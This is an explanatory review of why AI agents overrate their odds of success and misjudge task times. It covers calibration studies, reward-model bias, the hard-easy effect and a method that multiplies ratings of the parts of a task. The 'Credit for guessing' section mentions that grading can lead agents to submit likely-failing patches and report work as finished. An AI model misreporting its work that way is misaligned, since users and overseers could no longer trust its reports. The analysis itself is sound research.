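Stopping too soon could explain some of the overestimates of time. An agent might correctly forecast how long it would take to do the job properly, then decide too early that it has finished. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that Sol often stopped rebuilding a program after about half an hour, regardless of the program, and passed 82% of the hidden tests. Opus 5 typically worked for 93 minutes and passed 97%. But GPT-5's forecasts for Garikaparthi's six tool tasks were at least six times too long, and stopping too soon can't explain that because GPT-5 completed every task.

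### Too much time and too much confidence

An agent can overestimate both how long a task will take and its odds of success, because it can fail for reasons that extra time doesn't fix, such as misunderstanding the request. Suppose an agent predicts that a task will take 60 minutes and that it has a 90% chance of success. It finishes in 20 minutes, and similar agents succeed on half of such tasks. Its time forecast was three times the actual time, and its odds were 40 percentage points too high.

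For the students, the two errors were closely tied because success meant finishing by the date they had predicted. A date that was too early lowered their chance of success. For most of the agents in the coding studies, hidden tests decided the result, and those tests don't measure how long the work took.

If an agent has a deadline, overestimating how long the task will take should make it too pessimistic about finishing on time. An agent that expects to need 60 minutes should doubt that it can meet a 40-minute limit, even if it will finish in 20. Overestimating time therefore can't explain why agents overestimate their odds of success, and on tasks with a time limit it would partly hide that overconfidence.

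Underestimating tokens has the opposite effect. An agent that underestimates the tokens it will need will be too confident of staying within its budget, much as the students were of meeting their dates. This may have contributed to the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues measured on long coding tasks, where agents were limited to 70 tool calls. It can't explain their results on single functions, where the models had no such budget to manage.

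Overestimating its odds of success may also lead an agent to underestimate how many tokens it will use. Bai and colleagues found that agents generally used more tokens on tasks that every model failed than on tasks that every model solved. Suppose an attempt uses 1 million tokens if it succeeds and 3 million if it fails. With a true success rate of 35%, the average use is 2.3 million tokens. An agent that puts its odds at 80% but knows both token counts exactly expects to use only 1.4 million. If failures also take longer, overestimating its odds would shorten its time forecast too, so an agent that still overestimates its time must misjudge its speed by enough to outweigh this effect.

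On the program-rebuilding tasks, GPT-5.5, Sol and Opus 5 all tended to overestimate how long they would take, but only GPT-5.5 and Sol overrated their finished work. Correcting a model's time estimates therefore may not correct its confidence.

The agents' overconfidence is a planning fallacy only if they disregard what they know about their past results. The students knew that most of their projects had run late and still expected the next one to go to plan. An agent usually starts a session with no record of its earlier attempts, so it can't be disregarding one. Its training data may include text about how often AI models fail at such tasks, but much of that text describes older models. To show a planning fallacy, researchers would have to give an agent its own past results and find that it still forecast better ones.

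The agents' reasoning does resemble the students' in one way. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked models to explain their forecasts of how long they would take, the models took the inside view and listed the technical steps. A list of steps can make a forecaster too confident if it leaves out the ways each step could fail. It can also make the time forecast too long if the forecaster gives each step the time a person would need.

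## What else could make an agent's forecast too high?

An agent could combine the odds of its steps correctly and still be too confident, because its training may have taught it to sound sure. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in large amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. They then use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and makes it more likely to give answers like those that scored well.

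Pretraining alone seems to leave models well calibrated, at least on multiple-choice questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the four options matched how often those options were right, but the match was worse afterwards. These were the model's internal probabilities, not odds it stated in words.

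### Rewards for sounding confident

The scores often come from a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), these people often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn this bias.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a stated confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 and the other with 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even when the answer was bad.

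The effect of these reward models on the language models trained with them is less clear. Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B with one and tested it on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Llama3-8B's calibration error fell in nine of the 12 comparisons. When some of the training prompts also asked the model to state its confidence, the error rose in nine of the 12. That fits the proposed mechanism, because a reward model can reward high stated confidence only when the language model states how confident it is.

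The model didn't become less sure when its expected calibration error (ECE) fell. On a set of school maths problems, with step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which here gives 98.5% before the training and 99.6% after. The model was already almost certain of its answers before the reward model had any influence, so the reward model can't have caused most of its overconfidence.

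Preference training may harm a model's discrimination, meaning its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, more than its calibration. Matta and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-70B with a version that had received further preference training. With the further training, AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, which is no better than guessing, while calibration error improved slightly, from 0.365 to 0.325. But they used only 200 questions, and they measured confidence by how often 16 answers agreed rather than by asking the model for odds. Their appendix gives the same starting figures for Llama-3.3-70B, which was already tuned to follow instructions, so the comparison may show the effect of extra training rather than of preference training as a whole.

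Reinforcement learning can also use an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way, and its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. The part of its calibration error that came from overconfidence rose from 0.31 to 0.36, so most of that error was again present before the training.

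Ma and colleagues argue that this kind of training pushes a model towards certainty, because the model can earn the highest possible score by putting all its probability on one correct answer. But it would score just as well by spreading its probability over several correct answers, so the argument shows only that the score doesn't prevent such certainty. When they separately rewarded the model for stating confidence that matched its accuracy, its expected calibration error (ECE) across five maths benchmarks was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original model. The model was also as accurate as one trained on correctness alone.

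Agents may never have been rewarded for calibrated forecasts of their own success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that earlier work on rewarding calibrated confidence dealt with single answers, not with whether an agent eventually succeeds at a long task. Developers may do more of this training than they publish, and Claude Opus 5 tends to underrate its work, which suggests that training doesn't have to produce overconfidence. The training explanation would be less plausible if models that had only been pretrained gave equally high odds when asked to forecast an agent's success.

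### Credit for guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can then only gain by guessing. Suppose a wrong answer instead cost t/(1 − t) points. For a model with a probability p of being right,

average score from guessing = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from guessing is above zero only if p is greater than t. When t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

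*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on a set of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower. Accuracy gives a model no credit for declining to answer, and SWE-bench likewise gives an agent no credit for admitting that it is stuck.

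Such grading explains why an agent would submit a patch that will probably fail, and perhaps why it would report the work as finished. It doesn't directly explain high stated odds, because an agent that submits every patch gets the same benchmark score whether it honestly puts each patch's odds of success at 20% or claims 90%. The grading could raise the stated odds only if a habit of never admitting doubt spread from the agent's answers to its forecasts.

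### A preference for its own work

Language models tend to favour text they wrote, so an agent might overrate its own patch because the reasoning in it looks familiar. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks by having GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro judge their own patches and each other's. The last column of the table gives the success rate of the model that wrote the patches on the full set of 100 tasks.

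| Judge | Author of the patches | Average estimate | Author's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT | 74% | 35% |
| GPT | Gemini | 51% | 22% |
| Gemini | Gemini | 72% | 22% |
| Gemini | GPT | 91% | 35% |

GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19. GPT's patches deserved some of this advantage because they passed more often. Averaging the two judges cancels out that advantage, along with any difference in how lenient the judges are. On average, they gave their own patches 73% and the other model's 71%. This two-point preference is too small to distinguish from zero on 25 tasks, and it is much smaller than the overconfidence, which is at least 29 points in every row.

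A model's preference for its own finished work also can't explain forecasts made before the work begins, which is when Gemini's forecasts were highest. A model might still overrate its own abilities without favouring its own text. Researchers could test this by asking each model to forecast another model's success before the work begins.

### Its own answers as evidence

As an agent works, it rereads what it has written, including its own claims of progress. If it treats those claims as evidence, its confidence will rise even when it has learned nothing new.

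In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate policy questions over three rounds. After each speech, each model privately bet on its own chance of winning. The average bet rose from 73% to 83%, although the two sides' chances have to add up to 100%. In another version, each model debated a copy of itself and was told that its chance of winning was exactly 50%. The average bet was 50.0% after the first speech, 55.8% after the second and 57.1% after the third, though the last increase could be random.

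Some of that rise may have been a correction, because Gemini 2.0 Flash started at 36%. But a rise to 50% for that model would have lifted the average of the ten models by only 1.4 points, which leaves most of the rise unexplained. The debates also can't show that a model's own text made it more confident, because each model had to argue for one side and read its opponent's speeches.

A more controlled experiment found that a model became more confident in its answer when it could see that answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose a city's latitude from two options, then choose again. For the second choice, they either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". When the answer was hidden and the model got no advice, its confidence in its first choice barely changed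 on average. When the answer was visible, its confidence rose by 21 points and it never switched answers.

In an easier test, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes showed it a wrong answer as if it were its own. The model changed that answer about three quarters of the time, so it wasn't just copying.

Kumaran and colleagues also found that Gemma lowered its confidence too much when its first answer was hidden and the prompt said that another model disagreed with that answer. The drop was about 2.6 times as large as the rules of probability justified. This may help explain why confidence rose in Barkan's study of coding agents but fell in Kaddour's. The instruction in Kaddour's study to look for signs of confusion may have had the same effect as criticism.

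Agents already overestimate their chance of success before they start a task, so rereading their own text can't be the only cause. Rereading can add to their overconfidence, but if it were the main cause, their forecasts should be accurate before they start and worst at the end. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents' average confidence halfway through long tasks was 77%, but only 31% of attempts succeeded. At the final step, their confidence was still too high but better calibrated.

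### Tests the agent can't see

An agent judges its work by the request, but hidden tests often decide the result. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) writes the outcome of a step as R(s, a, c), where s is what the agent can see, a is what it does, and c is information that only the evaluator has. Suppose an agent adds a "forgot my password" link to a shop's website, and the form and the email both work. The work can still fail if the tests require the reset code to expire after an hour and the request never mentioned this.

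Leaving aside patches that pass without doing what the user asked,

odds of passing = odds of meeting the request × odds that the tests accept work that meets it

If an agent correctly puts its odds of meeting the request at 80%, but the tests accept only 60% of the work that meets it, the agent will pass 48% of the time.

The tests would have to be very strict to explain all the overconfidence in Kaddour's study. The forecasters gave GPT's finished patches an average 73% chance of being correct, and 35% passed. If 73% of the patches did what was requested, the tests rejected just over half of the correct ones. For Gemini, the tests would have had to reject 71% of the correct patches. Someone would have to check the failed patches by hand to see whether the tests are that strict.

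Strict hidden tests can make an agent overconfident when its forecast leaves out the chance that they reject good work, just as forgetting a step would. An agent that knew the tests rejected 40% of good work could multiply its odds by 0.6. *Prospective Hindsight* trained models on the gap between their predictions and the evaluator's verdicts, and both their calibration and their performance improved.

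Agents are also overconfident when they can check their work against a working example. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had a working copy of the program they were rebuilding but still overestimated their scores by about 20 points.

### Benchmarks full of hard tasks

Psychologists call people's overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect. Because of it, how biased a forecaster looks depends on the choice of tasks. Suppose

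stated odds = 60% + 0.3 × true odds

This forecaster predicts 87% on tasks with a true success rate of 90%, which is three points underconfident, and 66% on tasks with a true success rate of 20%, which is 46 points overconfident. A researcher who tested the same forecaster only on hard tasks would report a large bias.

Leng and colleagues' results for Llama3-8B show an extreme case. The table gives results from before preference training, with the model required to answer without reasoning first. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE. This sum equals the model's average confidence if it was overconfident at every confidence level, and is an upper limit on that average otherwise.

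| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 87% | 0.09 | 97% |
| Common sense | 72% | 0.21 | 93% |
| Counting objects | 48% | 0.51 | 99% |
| Professional knowledge | 48% | 0.43 | 91% |
| Common misconceptions | 41% | 0.46 | 87% |
| School maths | 12% | 0.86 | 98% |

Accuracy varied by 75 points, but implied confidence varied by only 12 points and was about as high for the hardest set as for the easiest. Nearly all the variation in this model's calibration error came from question difficulty.

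Benchmark designers look for tasks that current models fail, because a set that every model passes can't rank them. Selecting tasks this way can make even a calibrated agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent forecasts a 70% chance of success on each of 100 tasks and completes 70 of them. A designer then builds a benchmark from the 30 failures and 10 of the successes. If the agent's forecasts and results stay the same, it completes 25% of the benchmark tasks and its forecasts are 45 points too high, although they were calibrated on the original 100 tasks.

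Claude Opus 5 fits the hard-easy effect, since it underrated its work on tasks it found easy. But hard tasks can't be the whole explanation, because GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points on a set of tasks where it succeeded 73% of the time. A random sample of the jobs people give to agents would show how much overconfidence remains when tasks aren't selected for difficulty.

### Wishful thinking and the wish to impress

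Psychologists have also suggested that people may expect a project to succeed because they want it to, or claim to be sure because they want to look capable. The experiments on chains and deadlines provide only weak evidence for these motives. An imaginary $100 prize didn't change the estimates of Fischhoff's participants, and Buehler's students were just as optimistic when they knew the researchers would check their accuracy.

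Reward models give confident answers higher scores, and the effect of this is probably the closest thing a language model has to a wish to impress. But someone showing off should be more modest in private. Prasad and Nguyen had copies of the same model debate each other, and compared private bets with bets the opponent could see. The average opening bet was 64.1% in private and 63.5% in public, and both rose by about 11 points during the debate. A habit learned in training would produce this result because it would not depend on having an audience.

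Human debaters are about as overconfident as the models on average, but their estimates vary much more. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average, with a standard deviation of 35 points. The models' opening bets against other models averaged 73%, with a standard deviation of 8 points.

Wishful thinking should also have less effect on forecasts about someone else's work. The people who read about Buehler's students were less optimistic than the students. But Gemini's forecasts were more optimistic for GPT's patches than for its own, and GPT's forecasts for Gemini's patches were still about 29 points too high.

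## Does rating each part and multiplying help?

Agents overestimate their odds of completing whole tasks, even though the best current models can combine odds almost correctly when a prompt supplies them. An obvious remedy is to have the agent list the parts of a task, rate its odds of completing each one, and multiply the ratings. Psychologists call the listing step unpacking and have tested it on people since the 1990s.

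### Listing the parts

Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, explains why a list might change a forecast. When people judge the odds of something broad, such as death from disease, they think of a few typical cases, like cancer and heart attacks, and base their estimate on the evidence for those. A more detailed description reminds them of cases they would have missed, so their estimate rises.

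Kruger and Evans (2004) applied this idea to the planning fallacy. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* (Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, 2014) describes one of their experiments, in which people predicted how many days their Christmas shopping would take. Those who first listed everyone they were buying for predicted it would take longer. Listing subtasks also lengthened forecasts for formatting a document, and the longer forecasts were less biased because people had been underestimating their times.

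Listing the steps of a task differs from listing causes of death because any one disease can kill someone, but a task succeeds only if every step does. Each disease on the list makes death more likely, whereas each extra step adds time and another way to fail. Support theory therefore gives a reason to expect longer time forecasts, but people who see a long list of steps won't necessarily lower their estimate of the odds of success, and might even find the plan reassuring.

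Later experiments on time forecasts had mixed results. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 152 students how long it would take to format a dictionary entry. The average estimate was 8.5 minutes. It fell to 6.2 minutes when the question mentioned italics and boldface, which are quick to add, and rose to 12.7 minutes when the question mentioned special phonetic characters.

In another experiment, 101 students imagined getting ready for a date after a run. Those given no reminder estimated 58 minutes on average, with men and women weighted equally. Students reminded about taking off their running clothes, the first step, estimated 74 minutes, and those reminded about putting on their chosen outfit, the last step, estimated 49. Hadjichristidis and colleagues think mentioning a part changes estimates only if people wouldn't have listed it themselves. They found no significant effect when they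 mentioned typical parts, such as taking a shower. But the average estimate was still 65 minutes when the question mentioned the shower and 49 when it didn't, about the same difference as for the running clothes, so this is weak evidence that mentioning typical parts makes no difference.

In *Backward planning* (2016), Wiese, Buehler and Griffin cite two 1997 studies in which similar methods didn't work. They also note that unpacking helps less when a task has few parts, and that asking for a detailed plan can make people more optimistic. Moher's *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions* (2012) found a weaker effect for tasks in the distant future. Huang's *Unpacking Planning Fallacy* (2021) had online workers unpack a to-do list and found no reduction in the planning fallacy.

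The effect may also depend on why people feel unsure. In *Completion Time Estimates Under Epistemic versus Aleatory Uncertainty*, Carney and Ülkümen (2023) showed 1,150 online workers a recipe split into either 5 or 15 steps, with the same information in both versions. The 15-step version raised time estimates only among people who had first read an article that described cooking as a game of chance. Those who had read that it was a game of skill may have seen the extra steps as helpful instructions.

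Kruger and Evans couldn't tell whether a list makes forecasts better or only higher, because their participants' forecasts always started too low. Peetz, Buehler and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Bigger Not Better* with forecasts of personal spending, which people tend to underestimate for an ordinary week but not for a specific event. Some participants listed their expected purchases before forecasting, and the others did so afterwards.

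| Forecast | No list first: predicted | No list first: spent | List first: predicted | List first: spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coming week | $83 | $131 | $170 | $173 |
| Coming weekend | $60 | $73 | $117 | $79 |
| Vacation | $416 | $489 | $624 | $517 |
| Event of their choice | $48 | $51 | $105 | $80 |

The list removed the error for the week, but it made the other forecasts too high. It also didn't help predict who would spend the most. The correlation between predicted and actual spending was lower with the list, at 0.58 instead of 0.77 for the week and 0.19 instead of 0.80 for the weekend. People bought only about half the items they had listed for the week.

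### Calculating with the parts

People who only list the parts of a task can still form the overall estimate however they like. In a 2008 study by Forsyth and Burt, summarised on a Colby College page, people instead estimated a time for each part and added the times together, which reduced the planning fallacy.

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen explain in *When 2 + 2 should be 5* that people can safely estimate a job's total time by adding the average times of its steps, but not by adding their most likely times. Suppose a job has ten steps, and each takes 10 minutes four times out of five and an hour otherwise. Adding the most likely times gives 100 minutes, but an average step takes 20 minutes, so the job takes 200 minutes on average.

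Similarly, multiplying the odds of each step is exact only if each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. People also have to know that they should multiply. Nilsson and colleagues showed students the ratings they had given to the parts, but this mainly helped those who already multiplied, while the others averaged more consistently. An agent doesn't need to know this if a program does the multiplication.

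### Confidence Reasoning Graphs

King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, tested this division of labour in October 2026. A language model reads the record of an agent's finished run and estimates the chance that the agent succeeded, in four steps:

1. **Split the claim.** The model starts with the claim that the agent succeeded and splits it into smaller claims that are each necessary and together sufficient. It also rewrites general claims to fit the task. For a function that leaves the last number out of an average, "the bug is fixed" might become "the loop now covers every number once".
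2. **Attach evidence.** The model links each claim to events in the run and labels each event as supporting the claim, undermining it, or leaving it unverified. A correct result from the repaired function supports the claim about the loop. If the agent gave up on running the project's full tests, that leaves the claim unverified.
3. **Rate each claim.** In a separate call for each claim, the model sees the task, the evidence and a shortened record of the run, and gives the odds that the claim is true.
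4. **Multiply.** A program multiplies the ratings to get the odds that the agent succeeded.

In one example, an agent had to enrol an employee in health insurance, with steps that included opening a case, linking a survey and sending a notification. The model put the probability that each step was done at 93% to 96%, and these multiplied to 71%. Including its ratings of claims about company policy and database integrity lowered the estimate to 58%, even though the agent had succeeded.

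King and colleagues used 2,094 runs by the agents GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. The runs came from SWE-bench Verified, EnterpriseOps-Gym (office work such as managing calendars and personnel records) and SkillsBench (long tasks that come with written instructions). GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller open model Qwen-3.8 27B rated the runs. The table compares the product of the part ratings with a direct rating, where the same model read the whole run and gave a single figure.

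| Benchmark (success rate) | Rating model | Calibration error: direct | Calibration error: product | AUROC: direct | AUROC: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (73%) | Qwen | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| SWE-bench Verified (73%) | Sol | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (39%) | Qwen | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (39%) | Sol | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
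| SkillsBench (49%) | Qwen | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| SkillsBench (49%) | Sol | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

Multiplying reduced the calibration error in every row. With Qwen, each estimate cost 4 to 7 cents, while the runs cost between 15 cents and $1.06 on average.

Qwen's products also averaged close to the success rates, at 70%, 39% and 48% for the three benchmarks in the order of the table. Sol's averaged 59%, 15% and 40%. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, Sol's direct ratings were about 58 points too high, while its products were 24 points too low.

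### Did the models make a combining error?

To find out which step produced the improvement, King and colleagues left some steps out, using Qwen and a separate set of runs. When they only told Qwen to think in terms of claims and evidence before giving one figure, its calibration error was 0.38. When it read a finished graph of claims and evidence and then rated the whole, the error was 0.35. When it rated each part separately and the ratings were multiplied, the error was 0.10.

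A full list of conditions therefore changed Qwen's estimates very little until a program multiplied the ratings. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, Qwen's direct ratings averaged about 88%, while the products averaged 39%, the same as the success rate. Almost all of the overestimate seems to come from errors in combining the step ratings, rather than errors in the ratings themselves.

But Qwen had different information for each kind of rating. When it rated the whole from the graph, it had only the graph, without ratings for the individual claims. When it rated a claim, it also had the record of the run, cut off after the last step the evidence cited and with most of the other actions shortened. Reading about one claim at a time may have helped it detect real problems.

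The instructions also differed. Only the prompt for rating a claim described what each range of percentages meant and mentioned 50% as a reference point for claims the agent hadn't verified. Either difference could have lowered the ratings of the claims, and therefore their product, even if Qwen had no trouble combining odds.

Another comparison makes this less likely to be the main cause. When King and colleagues averaged the separate ratings instead of multiplying them, the calibration error was 0.51 on EnterpriseOps-Gym and 0.25 on SWE-Smith, a set of artificial coding tasks. These average about 0.38, the same error as when Qwen reasoned about claims and rated the whole run, although the two comparisons covered different numbers of runs. So the separate ratings were still high, and most of the drop came from multiplying them. Extra calls alone didn't help either. When Qwen judged each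 whole run ten times as a success or failure, and the share of successes served as its confidence, the calibration error was between 0.24 and 0.45.

Qwen's direct ratings could also be high because it rates everything high, which would look much like averaging the parts. A cleaner test would give the model its own ratings of the claims, with the same record and instructions, and ask it to combine them. If its answer was still well above the product, that would be an error in combining the ratings, unless there was good reason to think the claims tended to hold or fail together.

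### Does multiplying just lower every estimate?

Agents are usually overconfident, and multiplying the ratings of the parts can only lower the estimate. The gains might therefore come just from lower estimates, much as the spending lists raised forecasts without making them better at telling cases apart.

If multiplying lowered every direct rating by a fixed rule, the order of the runs would stay the same, and so would AUROC. Sol's AUROC rose on all three benchmarks, so its products contained information that its direct ratings lacked. But those direct ratings averaged as much as 97% on EnterpriseOps-Gym, which left little room to rank the runs. Qwen's AUROC barely changed on two benchmarks and fell from 0.66 to 0.57 on SWE-bench Verified, a drop too large to explain by chance. Qwen's AUROC also fell from 0.64 to 0.54 on runs by Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, although its calibration improved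 on those runs.

King and colleagues also compared rules for combining the same claim ratings. In this table, each rule gives estimates no higher than the one above it.

| Rule | EnterpriseOps-Gym: calibration error | EnterpriseOps-Gym: AUROC | SWE-Smith: calibration error | SWE-Smith: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Lowest rating | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
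| Product | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Lower Fréchet bound | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

The lower Fréchet bound, which assumes that the chances of failing add up, did worse than the product, so lowering the estimates as far as possible is not the best policy. But the product ranked the EnterpriseOps-Gym runs worse than the lowest single rating did. One reason may be that the product depends on how finely the model splits the task. If the model rates every claim at 95%, a run with six claims gets 74% and a run with twelve gets 54%, even if the work is equally good. Someone who only wants to know which runs to check first might do better to look at each run's lowest-rated claim.

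The most direct test of the objection is to lower the direct ratings by formula. King and colleagues did this with temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a number T:

ln(new/(1 − new)) = ln(old/(1 − old)) / T

When T is 3, for example, a rating of 90% becomes 68%. T was chosen for each method using runs with known results, then applied to Qwen's ratings on the benchmarks.

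| Benchmark | Direct | Direct, rescaled | Product | Product, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| SkillsBench | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Rescaling both methods shrank the gap between them by about three quarters on the two harder benchmarks, so most of the product's advantage there came from its lower estimates. The remaining gap may still overstate the product's advantage, because temperature scaling moves every rating towards 50% but never past it. If a model rates nearly every run above 50%, no value of T can bring its average down to a success rate of 39%. A formula that could also shift the ratings downwards might shrink the gap further.

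The products of Qwen's ratings had Brier scores of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 on the three benchmarks. Predicting each benchmark's success rate for every run would have scored about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.25. Qwen did nearly as well or slightly better without knowing those rates, which is useful when nobody has a record of past results. But its estimates did little to distinguish the runs that succeeded from those that failed.

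Qwen's good averages may also be partly due to luck. Three models checked a sample of the graphs and judged that only 42% to 64% of Qwen's claims on EnterpriseOps-Gym were necessary for the broader claim above them. Unnecessary claims make the product too low, because the agent can succeed even when they are false. If the average came out right anyway, Qwen probably rated the claims too highly, and the two errors canceled out. Sol's claims were judged necessary more often, at 65% to 80%, yet its products were far too low.

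### Rating a plan in advance

King and colleagues rated only finished runs. Their method can help a user decide whether to accept an agent's work, but someone deciding whether to give an agent a task needs an estimate of its odds of success before the work starts.

A plan provides much less evidence. Before a run, the agent can't point to a test that passed or a file it changed, so every claim about the result is unverified. Multiplying ten such claims would give 0.1% if the model rated each at 50%, but 60% if it rated each at 95% because the plan looked sensible. The answer would depend almost entirely on how reliable the model assumed the agent to be.

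Conditions for success also differ from steps in a plan. King and colleagues told the model to describe what must be true of the result, regardless of how the agent reached it. An agent that abandons its first approach for a better one can still satisfy every condition, but a forecast that multiplies the odds of each planned step would count the first change of plan as a failure.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

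In 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and human reasoning, used the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the error of listing many conditions for an event and multiplying their probabilities until the event seems almost impossible. His main example was a forecast by Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but Trump's odds on prediction markets were 74%. Trump won the nomination.

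An event with a 2% chance will sometimes happen, so the result doesn't prove that Silver was wrong. The market's odds are better evidence, because they show how much success in the early stages should have raised the odds of the later ones. But correcting the odds of only the last two stages would have raised Silver's forecast from 1.6% to 4.6%. To get a much higher figure, he would have had to give the earlier stages higher odds too.

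Yudkowsky describes three mistakes people make when they forecast an outcome by multiplying the odds of each stage. When they estimate the later stages, they forget to assume that the earlier ones succeeded, or they don't adjust the odds enough for it. They ignore other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely. Someone who already doubts the outcome will also be tempted to list more stages.

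Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work. Cryonics is the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman replied that his odds were already conditional on the earlier steps and that he knew of no other route nearly as likely as the one he listed. One commenter defended Yudkowsky's point about adjusting too little, arguing that if the early steps went well, cryonics had probably become large and successful. That would improve most of the later odds, and the commenter thought it was hard to allow for this in about 30 separate estimates. Others objected to calling the method itself a fallacy, and one recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used it all the time.

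Critics of the name have a point, because the mistakes are all in the inputs. But small mistakes matter more as the list grows. If an agent underrated each of ten steps as much as models underrated their safest guesses in the life-expectancy test (80.5% instead of 92%), it would put the chance of completing them all at 11% instead of 43%. Sol's multiplied estimates on EnterpriseOps-Gym show that models can err in this direction on real tasks. If a typical graph had ten claims, underrating each by about eight points would lower the estimated chance that all are true from 39% to 15%.

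Conditional ratings, which rate each part assuming the earlier parts succeeded, prevent the first mistake. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of understanding a request, and all five parts of the task succeed if it does and fail if it doesn't. Each part has a 70% chance when rated on its own, and multiplying these gives 17%. With conditional ratings, the first part has a 70% chance and each of the others has a 100% chance, so multiplying gives the correct answer of 70%. King and colleagues gave the formula for conditional ratings but didn't use it, because it requires more complicated questions and the answers might depend on the order of the claims.

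Each rating should also count every way the agent could complete the step, including switching to another approach or correcting a mistake. King and colleagues describe a run in which an agent gave a support case a status that the system rejected, then corrected it and completed the task. The graph included the rejection but not the correction. The model rated the claim about company policy at 10%, and the run's estimated chance of success fell to 8%.

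A long list of alternatives can cause the opposite error, as the forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out. Suppose an agent could use any of ten independent methods, each with a 2% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 18%. If the forecaster rounds each method's chance up to 10%, the estimate rises to 65%.

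## Does a record of past results help?

Someone who knows how often an agent has completed similar tasks can forecast its odds without listing any steps. The success rate already reflects every way those tasks went wrong, including ways nobody would have thought to list. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) recommended this outside view in *Intuitive Prediction*, partly because people are bad at judging the odds of a chain of events. A building project, for example, finishes on time only if no delivery is late and no workers strike.

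People can know the relevant record and still not use it. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells Kahneman's story of a team in Israel developing a high-school curriculum. The members' individual estimates of how long the work would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had needed from the same stage. He recalled that about 40% of them had never finished, and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

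The expert already knew all this when he made his own estimate. An estimate in months also could not include the 40% chance of never finishing, the figure most comparable to an agent's odds of failure.

### Pulling a forecast towards the average

The details of a case can still be informative. Kahneman and Tversky proposed combining them with the outside view in five steps, and used the example of a publisher who wants to forecast the sales of a novel:

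1. Choose a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases. The publisher picks other novels of the same kind.
2. Find the average result for the class, which is 4,000 copies, and how widely the results vary.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the case. The publisher likes the manuscript and expects to sell 12,000 copies.
4. Estimate how well such forecasts predict results, as a correlation r between 0 and 1.
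5. Move the estimate towards the class average:

corrected = average + r × (stated − average)

The publisher believes he could pick the better seller from two manuscripts 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky roughly estimate r by doubling this figure and subtracting 1, which gives 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. If the publisher's impressions had nothing to do with sales, r would be 0 and he should forecast 4,000 for every novel.

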